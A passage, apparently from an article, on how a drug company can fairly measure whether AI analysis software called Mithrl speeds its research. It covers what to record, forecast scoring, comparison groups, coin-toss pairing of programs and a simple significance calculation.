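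Three failures and one promising result are about what one would expect without AI. At all these companies, nobody knows which drugs the scientists would have chosen without the software, so even a long run of successes wouldn't show how much the software had contributed.

### What to record, and which programs to compare

A buyer can make a better comparison by planning it before installing the software. It should spend at least six months recording how its programs work now, because staff will misremember how long the old delays lasted.

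| What to record | What it can show | When to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Dates on which data arrive, analysis ends, the team decides and the next experiment starts | Whether faster analysis leads to faster decisions | After 6 months |
| Hours spent on analysis, and on checking the software's answers | Whether the software saves work or moves it | After 6 months |
| The team's forecast for each experiment, written beforehand | Whether its judgement improves | After a year |
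| Decisions the team reverses, and why | Whether speed causes mistakes | After 18 months |
| Money spent on each program before the company stops it | Whether weak programs end sooner | After 2 years |
| Patent applications, grants and rejections | Whether the discoveries are new | After 2 to 4 years |
| INDs, then trial results by phase | Whether programs get further | After 3 to 10 years |

Forecasts are the quickest way to measure judgement. Before each experiment, the team writes down the probability that the result will support its idea. Afterwards, the company squares the difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the result supports the idea and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. A lower average is better. The company should check that the two groups of programs run experiments of similar difficulty, because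 a team can score well by testing only what it already knows.

The comparison group matters because research can change for reasons unrelated to Mithrl. Suppose programs with Mithrl go from 60 days between experiments to 41, while similar programs without it go from 60 to 52 because the company bought a second sequencing machine. The software's effect is then 19 − 8, or 11 days. The comparison programs should also keep using the company's existing general AI models. Otherwise the test measures the benefit of AI in general rather than of Mithrl's product.

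Managers will be tempted to give new software to their slowest programs, which would probably speed up anyway because unusually bad delays rarely last. A fairer test is to pair programs by disease and stage, then toss a coin to decide which one in each pair gets the software first. The other can get it a year later.

Twelve programs with six cycles a year would produce 72 cycles, but the cycles within a program share staff, equipment and biology, so they are not independent. The company should therefore average the cycles within each program and compare the six pairs. If the software had no effect, the program using it would still be faster in all six pairs, or slower in all six, about 3% of the time (2/64). With five pairs the figure would be 6%, so six is about the minimum for a result to fall below the usual 5% threshold.

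It would also help to decide beforehand what result would justify renewing the contract. For example, the company could require the cycle to shorten by at least ten days without more reversed decisions or worse forecasts. The limit on reversals matters because a team that knows it is being timed can speed up its decisions by considering them less carefully.
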